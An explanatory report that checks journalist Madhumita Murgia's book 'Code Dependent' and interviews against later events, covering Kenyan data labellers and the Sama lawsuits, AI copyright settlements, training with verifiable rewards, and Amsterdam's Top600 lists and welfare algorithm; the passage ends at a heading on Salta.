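# Madhumita Murgia's Financial Times AI coverage and "Code Dependent" against later events

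## What did Madhumita Murgia write about AI, and which claims can be checked?

Madhumita Murgia is an Indian-British journalist who became the first AI editor of the Financial Times in early 2023. Her book *Code Dependent: Living in the Shadow of AI* came out in 2024. It is about people whose lives AI had already changed: workers in Nairobi who prepare the data that AI systems learn from, Amsterdam families whose sons the city had put on a list of likely offenders, and couriers whose pay is set by an algorithm. Murgia argued that harms like theirs got too little attention while people debated whether AI might one day wipe out humanity.

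### Career and the job of AI editor

Murgia has Oxford degrees in biology and clinical immunology and worked for a time on an HIV vaccine, according to her speaker biography, SXSW London's *Madhumita Murgia*. The interest that led to the book began in 2014, when she was a young editor at the technology magazine Wired UK. She told Publishers Weekly's *I, Robot* (2024) that she had started looking into data brokers, companies that collect records of what people do online and sell profiles of them. She then asked an advertising-technology company to decode the data from her own browser. The report covered where she worked and took holidays, how ambitious she was and her political leanings, according to The Week's *Code Dependent* (2024).

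Murgia was technology editor at the Telegraph before joining the FT in 2016, where she spent several years as European technology correspondent. The FT announced the AI editor post in February 2023. *FT creates AI editor role to lead coverage on new tech* (Tobitt, 2023) described a job covering the business, policy and science of AI and sharing expertise with reporters on other beats. Murgia held the post until November 2026, when the FT made her tech and AI news editor, in charge of its global news coverage of both (Roush, 2026, *FT promotes Murgia to tech and AI news editor*).

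Her own descriptions of the job differ a little from the announcement. In an interview excerpted in Roush (2023), *How the FT is leading the way by hiring an AI editor*, she said she was particularly interested in what AI does to daily life, "for better and worse". The fullest account is in her conversation with Hendrix (2024), *Finding the Humanity in an Automated World*. The FT's editor, Roula Khalaf, decided to create the post shortly before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, expecting a surge of public interest. Murgia and two colleagues had covered AI for years, and the hope was that they could "be the rational voices here". *Code Dependent* makes a personal argument that does not commit the newspaper.

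### The book's argument

The Kirkus review of *Code Dependent* quotes Murgia's definition of AI as "complex statistical software" for finding patterns in large sets of real-world data. Most of the systems she describes use machine learning, in which developers fit software to examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Many of those examples first need data labelling, in which people tag images, text or other data by hand so that a system can learn from them. Companies pay data workers, whom Murgia prefers to call "data labourers", to label data, rate AI outputs or moderate content. ChatGPT and its rivals use large language models, which are machine-learning systems trained to predict text.

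"Code Dependent" has ten chapters, with titles such as "Your Livelihood", "Your Body" and "Your Freedom", and each follows one person or a few people through one area of life. The first is about data workers in Nairobi and Sofia. Other chapters cover women who found deepfakes of themselves, which are realistic images, video or recordings made or altered with AI. They also cover Uber Eats couriers under algorithmic management, the use of software to assign work, set pay and discipline or dismiss workers. The Amsterdam list is a case of predictive policing, the use of data to estimate where crime will occur or who will commit it. Officials in Salta, Argentina, tried to predict teenage pregnancies. Murgia told the Women's Prize that the book covers eight countries, but the figure in her SXSW London biography is nine.

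Two claims recur in these stories. The first is that the people hurt are mostly those who were already disadvantaged, such as migrants, precarious workers, ethnic minorities and women. The second concerns agency, meaning people's control over their actions and the results. Murgia (2025), in *Book of the Week*, an extract in the Idler magazine, takes this idea from the psychologist Albert Bandura, who held that people exercise agency individually, collectively, and through proxies such as doctors or elected representatives.

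Murgia argues, roughly, that people lose agency when algorithms judge them. In her account, they often do not know it has happened. If they find out, they usually cannot see how the system works, because the company treats the workings as intellectual property and the institution using it trusts the output. The people who act on their behalf have less power to help than before. Responsibility is also harder to assign, because officials and companies can blame the software. Murgia thinks collective agency has grown in response, with gig workers and others organising against systems that none of them could question alone.

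Very little of this depends on the software performing badly. Murgia told The Week that what hurt people in her stories was mainly "the human failures in how we implement it", such as trusting a system too much and building no backup for its errors. In an interview with Helena Vieira of the LSE Business Review, she agreed that the book was about human error and regulatory failure. More accurate models since 2024 would therefore not by themselves show that Murgia was wrong, because a city can run an accurate model and still give families no way to challenge it.

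The book closes with ten questions for anyone who uses, buys or wants to protest against an AI tool. Murgia told Hendrix that the model was the DiVincenzo criteria, a short list of conditions that a working quantum computer has to meet, which she knew through her husband, a former quantum physicist. Among the ten, in paraphrase:

- What is a fair wage, worldwide, for data workers?
- How should companies compensate the writers, musicians and others whose work they train on?
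- Can the people rolling out a system be sure that it obeys the rules they would apply to any other device?
- Can someone who thinks an automated decision is wrong appeal to a human being?

The fifth item on the list in The Earthbound Report's *Book review* is whether companies clearly tell people that a product or service uses AI.

Murgia also looked for cases where AI helped, and found the best ones in medicine. In one, a doctor in rural India uses an app to spot signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Another involves knee pain. Black patients in the United States often report more of it than doctors can explain from their scans. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician and machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, trained a system on scans paired with the patients' own pain ratings. By Murgia's account, it predicted Black patients' pain much better than doctors did. Using patients' ratings made the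 difference, because a system trained on doctors' readings would have learned to miss the same pain.

In *Code Dependent*, Murgia called herself an "inveterate techno-optimist", a phrase quoted in Open Magazine's *A Manifesto for AI Users*. She attributed this partly to her scientific training and partly to Wired's rosy view of new inventions. In June 2024 she told Hendrix that she had become "much more of a realist" but was not a pessimist "yet".

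### When Murgia wrote it

Picador published the book in Britain in March 2024 and Henry Holt in the United States that June, but much of the text is older. Murgia told Esquire's *How To Take Back Your Life From AI* (2024) that she submitted the manuscript two months after ChatGPT came out, which would be around the end of January 2023. She told Hendrix that the writing took about 16 months and the whole project two years, so most of the reporting probably dates from 2021 and 2022.

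Parts of "Code Dependent" must have been written after ChatGPT's release. The closing pages mention the Bletchley Declaration, a statement on AI risks that governments signed at a British summit in November 2023, and the Idler extract refers to the effects of ChatGPT "over the past year". Murgia also told Esquire that ChatGPT's arrival led her to interview the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang for the final chapter. The case studies mostly describe AI before ChatGPT, while the passages on generative AI (software that produces text, images or code) describe it as it stood in 2023. In interviews from 2024, Murgia sometimes went further than she had in print.

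### Reviews, and Oldfield's objections

*Code Dependent* was shortlisted for the first Women's Prize for Non-Fiction. Kirkus Reviews gave it a starred review, and Publishers Weekly's 2024 review called it "biting and skeptical". Its publisher, Pan Macmillan, quotes The Times comparing it to *No Logo*, Naomi Klein's 1999 attack on global brands, though publishers naturally quote only praise. Some reviewers had reservations about the argument. Huzaifa Omair Siddiqi, in The Wire, thought that ethical questions like those Murgia lists hide what is really a political problem.

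The harshest review was Marie Oldfield's *Code dependent* (2024), in the LSE Review of Books. Oldfield found the case studies compelling but nearly everything else weak, objecting that the book states no method, gives no reasons for its choice of subjects, uses "cherry-picked" research, makes technical mistakes and has little balance.

Oldfield is largely right about method, and the best evidence comes from Murgia herself. Carl Miller, in *Guilt by Algorithm*, quotes the book's aim of finding encounters with AI that "clearly showed the consequences of our dependence on automated systems", which means choosing cases by their outcome. Murgia told the Women's Prize that she had "unconsciously chosen" marginalised people, noticed this partway through, and then took up the hypothesis that AI makes inequality worse. She told Iyer (2024), in *Time To Hold Big-Tech Accountable For Using Cheap Labour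 In Artificial Intelligence*, that the pattern had emerged "organically". She also said, at the event in Data & Society's *Living in the Shadow of AI and Data*, that she had wanted from the start to get away from Silicon Valley. A reporter who sets out to avoid the technology's wealthiest beneficiaries will meet many people who are doing badly out of it. That is a good way to find a story, but she cannot test the hypothesis on the same people who led her to it.

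Selection may also have had the opposite effect, making data work look better in the book than it usually is. In *How Vulnerable Low-Wage Workers Power AI Algorithms*, an extract on the website Literary Hub, Murgia writes that it was hard to find a labelling company that would let her meet its workers without much interference. The companies that agreed may well have been better employers than those that refused.

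The charge of technical error is harder to settle. Oldfield objects that Murgia never defines "algorithm" and that the description of machine-learning models on page 9 is wrong, but does not quote or correct the description. The published extracts are mostly accurate enough for a general reader, though some passages are loose. In the Idler extract, Murgia calls machine-learning systems "mysterious entities with unknowable cognitive patterns". Her own example undercuts this. Researchers building a Covid-19 detector had used X-rays of small children as the comparison group, so the model learned to tell children from adults, and somebody evidently worked that out. She also told Publishers Weekly that there is no "cognition" in these systems. Oldfield is wrong to treat the picture of large workforces sorting images for an algorithm as a sign that Murgia does not know how developers build one.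 Labelling by hand is an ordinary step in machine learning, and a whole industry does it.

Oldfield overstates the problem with the book's balance. The book includes medical chapters and Murgia's report that data work lifted people out of poverty. Murgia also questions the tuberculosis app. She asked the doctor about the danger of trusting it too much, and told Hendrix she worried about a two-class system in which only the well-off see a human. Oldfield has a better point about consent, which the book discusses for faces but not for X-rays.

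A single well-documented case proves that something has happened, and it can show how, step by step, which a survey rarely can. It is also enough to refute a sweeping claim, such as the belief that AI systems teach themselves without human labour. But it doesn't show how often the thing happens. "Harm falls mostly on marginalised groups" is a claim about proportions, and to support it one would need to know about everyone the systems affected, including the people who benefited and those who noticed nothing. Murgia concedes some of this when she calls her interviews with a dozen or so gig workers "a drop in the ocean".

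Cause is also hard to establish. *Revealing human hands and faces behind AI*, a review in Diplomatic Courier, observes that the underlying injustices existed before AI and that AI speeds them up. To find out how the Amsterdam list affected a boy, one would want to compare him with similar boys who were known to the police but not on the list.

There are still two reasons to expect Murgia's thesis to hold beyond the people she happened to meet. Miller points out that poor people have the most contact with state services, so governments hold more data about them, and companies send labelling work to places where wages are low.

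### Facts, forecasts and priorities

Her claims are of three kinds, and each needs different evidence. Before testing a claim, one has to be sure it is hers. For instance, "The great false hope of Silicon Valley is automation" comes from the founder of a labelling company, and the line about AI shattering "our illusion of free will" comes from Pan Macmillan.

Reported facts include what data workers earned, what the Amsterdam authorities sent to parents and how Uber Eats calculated distances. Court records, audits, official documents and other reporters' work can confirm or contradict these. If a city scrapped its list in 2025, an accurate account of 2022 would still be accurate, though it would be worth finding out why the city scrapped it. Some of the facts are statistics that Murgia took from other people's research, and these need tracing to the source. Figures she gave in interviews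 also need checking. She told Vieira that about 98 per cent of deepfakes online are pornographic and that 99 per cent of those depict women, but the two figures are reversed in the interview with Iyer, a slip that barely affects her point.

Murgia seldom gave her forecasts a date or a measurable result, so by December 2026 one can judge at most whether events have moved in the direction she expected. She made two forecasts about data work that are in tension. In the book, she writes that labellers are training the systems that will "eventually" replace them, but in the interview with Iyer she predicted "a huge appetite for more labelling". Both could come true, one after the other. Much depends on how far developers can do without human labels, for example through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which trains a model by trial and error on tasks whose answers software can check,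 such as mathematics or code. She also told Esquire that "there will be regulation because regulation is required". This is both a prediction and a wish, and only the prediction can be checked, against the laws that governments have passed and enforced.

The third kind is a judgement about what deserves attention. Murgia told Hendrix that people were more comfortable discussing existential risk (the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future) than present-day harms (those AI systems already cause, such as wrongful decisions, low pay and abuse). Part of this can be checked by looking at where money, laws and news coverage went, and whether concern about one problem took anything away from the other. The rest depends on how one weighs a certain, limited harm against an uncertain, possibly total one, and two people who accept every fact in the book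 can still disagree about that. Later events can change the harms being weighed, for instance if AI systems turn out to be far more capable, or harder to control, than Murgia assumed in 2023.

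## What has happened to the people whose labour and writing train AI?

Murgia begins *Code Dependent* with data workers because building an AI system begins with them. In Nairobi she met workers at Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing company that labelled data for clients such as Meta. In Sofia she met refugees who labelled images from home for a Bulgarian company, Humans in the Loop. Meta ended its contract with Sama in the spring of 2026, more than a thousand people lost their jobs, and by November Sama was going into liquidation.

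### Better jobs, with little say

Sama recruited mostly in Kibera, a large, poor settlement in Nairobi. Murgia told Vieira that nearly every worker she met there had come from manual work, such as selling chicken patties in the street, domestic work or construction. Labelling gave them sick pay and a steady wage. Some could now pay for their children's schooling or a better home, though often still in Kibera.

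The workers had hourly labelling targets and limits on their breaks. Many did not know which company they were labelling for. Those who did often could not say, because clients, including Meta, required non-disclosure agreements. Murgia told Hendrix that many workers could not name the client even to a lawyer.

Sama's staff were more mixed than this suggests. BehanBox's *Data work under Big Tech is a form of modern slavery* (2026) includes an interview with Joan, who had trained in business administration and left a job at a school after her sister told her about Sama's friendly open office and eight-hour days. Hellerstein's *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech* (2023) describes a man she calls Wabe, who taught science to university students before joining Sama.

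Murgia told Iyer in March 2024 that workers at the companies she visited were not mistreated and that the environment was not "toxic", but this was too favourable to Sama. Fairwork (2025), an Oxford research project that scores employers on labour standards, first assessed the company in 2023 and heard from workers about a "culture of fear", bullying and sexual harassment. Sama began with no points out of ten and reached five after agreeing to 24 changes. When Fairwork returned, it could not confirm that seven of the changes had been made, and the score fell to three. One worker said that managers controlled even toilet visits.

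Neither Murgia nor Fairwork had a representative sample. Murgia saw only companies willing to let her in. Sama refused Fairwork access to its sites for the second assessment, so Fairwork found its 32 interviewees through unions, other contacts and social media, a method that probably favoured unhappy workers. Yet both found people who saw problems and had no safe way to raise them. Fairwork's interviewees blamed this partly on short contracts. Sama gave nobody a permanent contract, and between contracts it "benched" workers, who waited unpaid for a renewal that might not come.

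The freelancers in Sofia had more freedom. They worked at home with little pressure from targets, and Murgia called it "a very uplifting job". Heba (spelled Hiba in reviews of the book), an Iraqi refugee supporting a husband and three children, often worked in the evenings until a new shift system stopped her from working at night. She thought this was unfair, complained directly to the client, and lost access to the platform for a month as a result. Vieira's interview does not include the company's side. Losing access was a heavy penalty for Heba's household. According to The Week, the family earned $600 to $1,200 a month from labelling, spent about $1,600, and made up the difference by helping to run a beauty salon.

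### What the workers earned

Murgia gave several hourly rates in interviews, not all for the same group of workers. She told Vieira that data workers in Nairobi earned about $3 and the freelancers in Sofia $4. The Sofia figure roughly matches the book, in which Heba makes at least four euros an hour. She told Esquire that people working on technology inside Tesla cars earned $2.50. She did not say where they worked, but Nairobi is a reasonable guess, since she told Hendrix that firms like Sama did such work for Tesla. With Hendrix and Iyer, she also used $4 loosely for data workers in poorer countries generally.

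Murgia's figure for pay in Nairobi looks high. According to Fairwork, Sama raised its lowest Kenyan salary in August 2025 to 30,805 shillings a month, about $238. That is roughly $1.40 an hour for a 40-hour week, less than half of what Murgia reported. But Boing Boing's *Kenyans from "the toughest neighborhood on earth" trace pixels all day* (2018) supports her report that the jobs were a step up. It put pay at Samasource, Sama's earlier name, at $9 a day, when informal work nearby paid about $2.

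Some of the gap may be the difference between the lowest pay and typical pay, although Murgia called her $3 figure the "minimum living wage", which sounds like the lowest rate. Sama also said it based its pay on a living wage, and Fairwork gave it the point for doing so in 2023. Fairwork withheld the point two years later because Sama's calculation left out the cost of feeding a worker's dependants.

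### Where people come into training

Murgia told Hendrix in June 2024 that AI "isn't a self-learning technology", and she told Publishers Weekly that it needs millions of humans to power it. ThePrint's *Neither artificial, nor intelligent* reports that she made the same point to an audience in New Delhi. Whether she was right depends on the stage of training.

Her description fits image recognition well. A worker draws a box around each pedestrian in a street photograph. The software predicts where the pedestrians are, compares its prediction with the worker's boxes, and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the error. After enough photographs, it can find pedestrians in unlabelled pictures.

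Large language models get most of their training without labels. The model predicts the next word of a text, and the text itself supplies the right answer. People wrote that text, but nobody hired them to train a model. So the claim was already too broad in 2024, and even in 2017, when Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself, without any human games.

A model that can predict text is still poor at following instructions, so developers turn to paid workers again. The workers write good answers for the model to imitate, then compare pairs of the model's own answers and pick the better one. Developers train a second model to predict those choices, use its predictions to score the first model's answers, and train the first model to earn higher scores. OpenAI used about 40 contractors to write and compare answers for InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT.

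Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs no human rater. For example, a model might be asked for the remainder when 7^100 is divided by 5. The answer is 1, because 7^4 is 2,401, which leaves a remainder of 1, and 7^100 is (7^4)^25. The model writes eight solutions, and without anyone reading them, a short program compares the last line of each with the stored answer. If two are right, they score 1, the other six score 0, and the average is 0.25. Training then makes the two correct solutions more likely, because each scored 0.75 above the average, and the six wrong ones a little less likely, because each scored 0.25 below it.

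Somebody had to write the problem, work out the answer and build the checker. But the checker can use that one stored answer to mark a million attempts, while a human rater has to look at every pair. The problem also has to be chosen with some care, because division by 5 leaves only five possible remainders. A model that guesses at random will be right about one time in five, and the program will reward it.

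DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, gave the best-known demonstration in January 2025. It trained a model called R1-Zero on problems with checkable answers, without first tuning it on worked solutions. The model's score on the AIME, a hard American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent, but it wrote badly and mixed languages. For the finished model, R1, DeepSeek added several thousand worked examples that human annotators had helped to clean up. For questions without checkable answers, it used a score based on preferences. In May 2025 a team led by Andrew Zhao at Tsinghua University went further with a model that set its own coding problems while a program checked the results, though this model, like R1-Zero, had first learned from human text.

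Murgia's denial that AI is self-learning therefore holds up poorly for mathematics and code, although even models in those fields still depend on an enormous amount of human writing. Her stronger claim to Iyer, that more labelling was "the only way to increase technical sophistication", is now plainly false.

### Which human work shrank and which grew

Murgia made a more modest prediction to Esquire in June 2024 that more AI systems would mean more data labour. A year later, Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, one of the largest companies supplying that labour, and hired its chief executive, according to Fortune's *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal* (2025).

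Scale then cut 200 employees, 14 per cent of its staff, and stopped working with 500 contractors, according to a Mashable report reposted as *That is all* (2025). The timing suggests that the cuts were due to departing customers rather than machines replacing labellers. OpenAI was phasing out its work with Scale and Google planned to leave, amid worries that Meta would learn about its rivals' plans. Scale said it was restructuring around business and government contracts and would hire hundreds of people for them.

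Events at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, are better evidence that the work itself has changed. In September 2025 the company dismissed about 500 of its general "AI tutors", who labelled and rated data, and said it would increase its number of specialist tutors tenfold. Mercor, which recruits such specialists, said the following month that it had more than 30,000 contractors, who earned over $85 an hour on average. That is about sixty times the lowest rate at Sama. Doctors, lawyers, bankers and programmers write difficult tasks from their own fields. Where a program cannot check the answer, they also write marking criteria, which another model can apply to thousands of attempts.

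Routine labelling continued into early 2026, when people in Nairobi were still labelling video from Meta's smart glasses. More than 1,100 people lost their jobs when that one contract ended. None of these figures counts all the world's data workers, so nobody can check Murgia's forecast exactly. Demand for data workers grew along with the number of AI systems, at least through 2025. She had expected "factories" with thousands of people, possibly in poorer countries, but the best-documented growth is in work for people with professional qualifications. Very few of the workers she met in Kibera could apply for those jobs.

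Murgia also forecast that AI would replace its own labellers, and none of the dozens she spoke to had realised this might happen. The Sama workers did lose their jobs, but the evidence points to a lost contract, and there is no sign that software had learned to do the labelling.

### The Kenyan workers against Meta and Sama

Most of the litigation concerns content moderation, which Sama did for Facebook until early 2023. Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta, in Nairobi in May 2022. He said he had earned about $2.20 an hour for reviewing posts that included beheadings and child abuse, and that the job advertisements had not warned applicants about such material. He also alleges human trafficking. Sama called the allegations "disappointing and inaccurate", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Kenya*. Meta did not comment directly on the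 case, but had previously said it took its responsibility to reviewers seriously.

In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop moderating content and dismissed more than 180 people, who brought a second case. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no power over a foreign company and that it had never employed the moderators. A judge rejected the jurisdiction argument in April 2023, and the Court of Appeal rejected it in September 2024, according to *Kenya*, by SOMO, a Dutch research group that studies multinational companies. The appeal ruling decided only that the workers could sue Meta in Kenya, not whether Meta had wronged them.

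The strongest health evidence came from the second case. Shopifreaks' *Sama, a Nairobi-based AI outsourcing firm, laid off more than 1,000* (2026) refers to court claims of severe post-traumatic stress disorder, depression and anxiety among 140 former moderators. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, examined the claimants, and their lawyers filed his diagnoses in December 2024. The diagnoses show that many people were seriously ill well over a year after the work ended, but not how common such illness is among moderators, because everyone examined was suing over the job and there was no comparison group. Data Workers' Inquiry (2024) published an account by a woman who moderated for Meta through Sama and describes colleagues, many of them mothers, living with long-term effects.

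The number of claims has kept growing. Thirty former moderators are seeking 3.6 billion shillings, about $28 million, from Meta and Sama, Muthoni reports in *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

Workers have also organised. In May 2023, more than 150 moderators for Meta, OpenAI and TikTok's owner ByteDance formed what the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre calls Africa's first content moderators' union. Labellers later set up the Data Labelers Association. This supports Murgia's point about collective agency. But according to Fairwork, Sama had not recognised any independent workers' body by late 2025, even though it had adopted a policy on freedom of association.

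The Kenyan government took the companies' side. Two months after the appeal ruling, it put forward the Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, which would make the outsourcing company answerable for any claim by an employee, so workers could still sue a firm like Sama but not its client. In December 2024, President William Ruto told a public meeting attended by a Sama representative, "we have changed the law. So, nobody will take you to court again". But the bill had not become law. It had its first reading in the Senate in March 2025, according to Mzalendo's parliamentary tracker, *The Business Laws (Amendment) Bill, 2024*.

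The bill reached its third reading there on 7 August 2025. Nderi (2025) reports in *Kenya* that tech workers have asked the High Court to declare the process unconstitutional, and that they allege Meta and Sama lobbied for the bill. Meta denies advocating for it. *Senate resists court challenge to tech firms' immunity law*, from Radio Generation, reports that the Senate wants the court to dismiss the petition as speculative. In July 2026 the bill was before the National Assembly, and unions were asking for changes to three of its clauses (Kipruto, 2026, *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*).

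By then Sama had lost its Meta contract. In February 2026 two Swedish newspapers, working with Kenyan journalists, revealed that labellers in Nairobi were watching footage from Meta's Ray-Ban glasses in which wearers used the toilet or had sex. Meta paused the work in March and then ended the contract. On 16 April Sama gave 1,108 employees, roughly a third of its Kenyan workforce, six days' notice that they would lose their jobs. WeeTracker's *Kenyan Data Workers Who Flagged Meta Smart Glasses Sex Videos Fired* (2026) suggests that the workers lost their jobs for speaking out. The timing is consistent with that, but also with Meta trying to distance itself from a privacy scandal. Sama said it had tried to keep the work, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026).

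Sama also said in April that it would carry on with labelling and model evaluation. Less than seven months later, it told creditors that it was winding down and selling its assets, and it blamed the lawsuits (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). Losing the Meta contract probably hurt the company too.

The liquidation makes the bill matter more, because workers who can sue only a closed contractor may win a judgment and collect little or nothing. The Oversight Lab, a Kenyan organisation that represents many of the workers, called in November for compensation and tighter regulation of outsourcing. Ngugi (2026) reports in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* that the group objects to a model that leaves workers to pursue a contractor while the client benefits.

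### Payment for writers and artists

Writers and artists supply training data too, usually without being asked. Esquire asked Murgia a reader's question about the New York Times, which had sued OpenAI in December 2023 for using its articles. She said she did not know how such disputes would end: "Maybe it's a financial deal where we're compensated for what we've produced".

On 29 April 2024, less than two months before Esquire published the interview, Murgia's own employer, the Financial Times, announced an agreement that let OpenAI use its journalism to improve its models and show attributed summaries and quotations in ChatGPT. The companies did not disclose the price. Murgia told Esquire that she was both reporting on the issue and personally affected by it, but the published interview does not mention the agreement, and it should have. She had a conflict of interest, because the FT earns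 money from a company she covers and had already chosen the outcome she suggested. That is not evidence that the deal changed what she wrote, and her criticism of unpaid scraping hardly served OpenAI's interests.

Other publishers also made deals with AI companies. The Associated Press and Axel Springer had signed with OpenAI in 2023, News Corp followed in May 2024, and the New York Times licensed its work to Amazon in May 2025 while its lawsuit against OpenAI continued. Others sued, including Mashable's owner, Ziff Davis, which took OpenAI to court in April 2025.

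Two American rulings in June 2025 partly favoured AI companies. In a case against Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, an exception to copyright, but that building a permanent library of pirated ones was not. Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the writers suing it had not shown harm to the market for their books, but he added that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances. European rulings were also mixed. In November 2025 a Munich court found that OpenAI had infringed copyright in song lyrics that its models had memorised, while the High Court in London rejected most of Getty Images' case against the image-generator company Stability AI.

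The largest payment was for pirated books. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, before legal fees and any split between author and publisher. Murgia's guess was a good one, although this deal paid for how the company had obtained the books, and Alsup's ruling left it free to train on copies it had bought. Licensing money goes first to whoever owns the rights, which for newspaper articles is usually the publisher. Data workers have no comparable right in the labels they produce, and a full year's pay at Sama's lowest rate was slightly less than the sum paid for a single book.

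## What became of the systems that judged, paid, diagnosed or depicted people?

Most of the other people in *Code Dependent* had AI used on them by a city, a company, a hospital or a stranger, and had no part in building it. The best later evidence is about the Amsterdam lists, because the Dutch justice ministry's research centre tested whether one of the lists worked.

### The Amsterdam lists

In 2011 Amsterdam started the Top600, a list of people who kept committing burglaries, robberies and assaults. Each person got a liaison officer, who coordinated the police, probation service, care providers and others. A second list, the Top400, covered people aged 12 to 23 with shorter records who seemed to be sliding into crime.

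Murgia partly misdescribed the lists in her interview with Vieira. She said the people on the first list had records, though not necessarily for serious crimes, and that the second consisted largely of their siblings. But *The effectiveness of the Top600 programme* (Beijersbergen, Tollenaar and colleagues, 2023) describes 516 people who joined the first list between 2012 and 2015. They were 24 on average and had about twelve criminal cases each, three of them for the serious offences the programme targeted. As for the second list, the justice minister told parliament in written answers that siblings went on a list only if they met the criteria themselves (Tweede Kamer, *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen*, 2022). Keeping younger siblings out of crime was an official aim, which may explain Murgia's mistake about that list.

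Analysts did most of the selecting without AI, using rules simple enough for a spreadsheet. According to the Algorithm Register's *Person-centred approach*, they counted arrests, convictions and other records, then checked who met every condition. For the Top400, a young person needed a record of arrests and at least three of seven warning signs, such as truancy or an arrest between the ages of 12 and 14.

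The exception was ProKid Plus, a police tool the city tried once, in July 2016. ProKid's developers used logistic regression on police data from 31,769 adolescents, according to *Identifying potential offenders on the basis of police records* (2017). This kind of model gives each fact about a person a weight and converts the total into a probability, in this case of later offending. PILP, a Dutch group that brings human rights cases, says the tool helped put 125 children and young people on the Top400. The minister said each had also been arrested at least once as a suspect, and that staff checked every name.

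The minister said ProKid Plus was not AI because it was not "self-learning". That is a narrow definition, since fitting weights to past cases is machine learning even if the weights then stay fixed. Murgia therefore had good reason to include the tool in a book about AI. ThePrint reports her as saying that the tool used children's family situations and missed classes, but the minister said it used police records. Her reported description seems to confuse ProKid Plus's inputs with the Top400's warning signs.

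Murgia's account of what the lists did to people was better supported. Damien Sardjoe, who joined the Top600 at 14 after two arrests for street robbery, told the Taipei Times (2021) that police raided his home whenever there was a crime in the area and routinely stopped him in the street. Murgia also said that in many cases nobody had informed the parents. The city said it handed each person a letter and told the parents of minors. Perhaps many parents knew that their sons were on a list but not why, as the newspaper Het Parool reported in a November 2022 headline.

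The minister's answers provide the best support for her argument about agency. Putting someone on a list was not a formal decision under Dutch administrative law, so nobody could appeal against it. People could ask the city to erase their data, and the mayor ruled on the request. They could object if she refused, but by December 2022 no such objection had succeeded. However, the city dropped the ProKid Plus tool after the trial because young people and their parents could not understand how it weighed the risks.

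ThePrint also reports Murgia's finding that ProKid led children to commit more crimes. Only a comparison with similar children could show that. Beijersbergen and colleagues made a similar comparison for the Top600, using a control group of 709 people who had narrowly missed the list or whose programme never started. They matched people in the two groups on age and criminal history, then compared the change in each group's offending, allowing for time in prison.

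Offending fell in both groups, but less among people on the list than in the control group. Their rate of serious offences did not change, while the control group's fell. The city had been reporting falls in reoffending of 31 to 49 per cent, but Beijersbergen and colleagues found a fall of 20 per cent. The figures differed mainly because the city had not allowed for time spent in prison, when people could hardly reoffend. Since the control group improved more, the programme probably did not cause even the 20 per cent fall.

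This is strong evidence that the Top600 did not achieve its main aim, but much weaker evidence that it made people offend more. The researchers found good matches for only 43 per cent of the people on the list, and those they matched were older and had fewer recent serious cases than the rest. Before matching, offending was rising among people about to join the list and already falling among the controls. Police also catch more of the offences committed by people they watch closely.

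The evaluation led Amsterdam to abolish the Top600, though slowly. In February 2025 Mayor Femke Halsema told the city council that a new method would replace it, according to NL Times' *Amsterdam changes approach against Top 600 repeat offenders* (2025). The neighbouring town of Amstelveen told its councillors that the new method would also replace the Top400, by then renamed Safe Alternative (Gemeente Amstelveen, *Ontwikkeling Top600*, 2025). By January 2026 the city had abolished the Top600, Hielkema (2026) reports in *Afglijdende jeugd eerder aangepakt*.

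Under the new plan, police, prisons and care providers nominate people and decide together who needs a coordinator. They review each case regularly, instead of after two years as under the old system. The city dropped the aim concerning siblings because it led outsiders to assume the whole family was criminal. It also promised to give parents and former participants a say and to set up an independent committee to examine people's legal protection. Murgia would have wanted much of this. But the plan gives officials more discretion than a fixed count of arrests did, and Murgia told Vieira that researchers had found a lot of racism among officers dealing with these families.

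### Fairer designs, and tools the police gave up

Amsterdam also tried to build a fairer welfare algorithm, Smart Check, which scored applications for benefits so that investigators could concentrate on those likely to contain serious errors. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes a careful project. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, excluding gender, nationality and age, and was fairly easy to inspect. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations and defined fairness as wrongly investigating different groups at equal rates.

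The first version failed that test in May 2022. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few authorities do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people and women. To correct the model, the developers gave past errors by non-Western applicants less weight in the training data and errors by Western applicants more. That evened out the rates for Dutch and non-Dutch people. But some biases remained when the city tried the model on live applications, including one against women, and the city scrapped the system, according to the Pulitzer Center.

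Smart Check fits poorly with Murgia's view that the failures are mainly human, because the city did most of what critics ask for and still could not make the model fair by its own standard. But testing led the city to drop a bad system before relying on it. A council representing benefit recipients had wanted the city to stop much earlier, arguing that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, too few to justify scoring everyone.

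Dutch police have given up two other prediction tools. In August 2023 they stopped using one that estimated who might become violent, according to NL Times' *Police no longer use algorithm that predicts who will become violent* (2023). The other, CAS, divided neighbourhoods into 125-metre squares and estimated where crime was likely. The police phased it out from 1 December 2025, according to the Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*. In the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2026), the justice minister said that its benefit was unclear and its shortcomings were not worth the effort of fixing. He said the police had heard concerns about discrimination but had no reports of it happening.

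The EU's AI Act now bans systems that predict whether someone will offend solely from profiling or personality traits. It allows other crime prediction under strict conditions. A list based on a person's own arrests and convictions would probably fall outside the ban, so the law alone would not have ended the Top600.

### Predicting pregnancies in Salta

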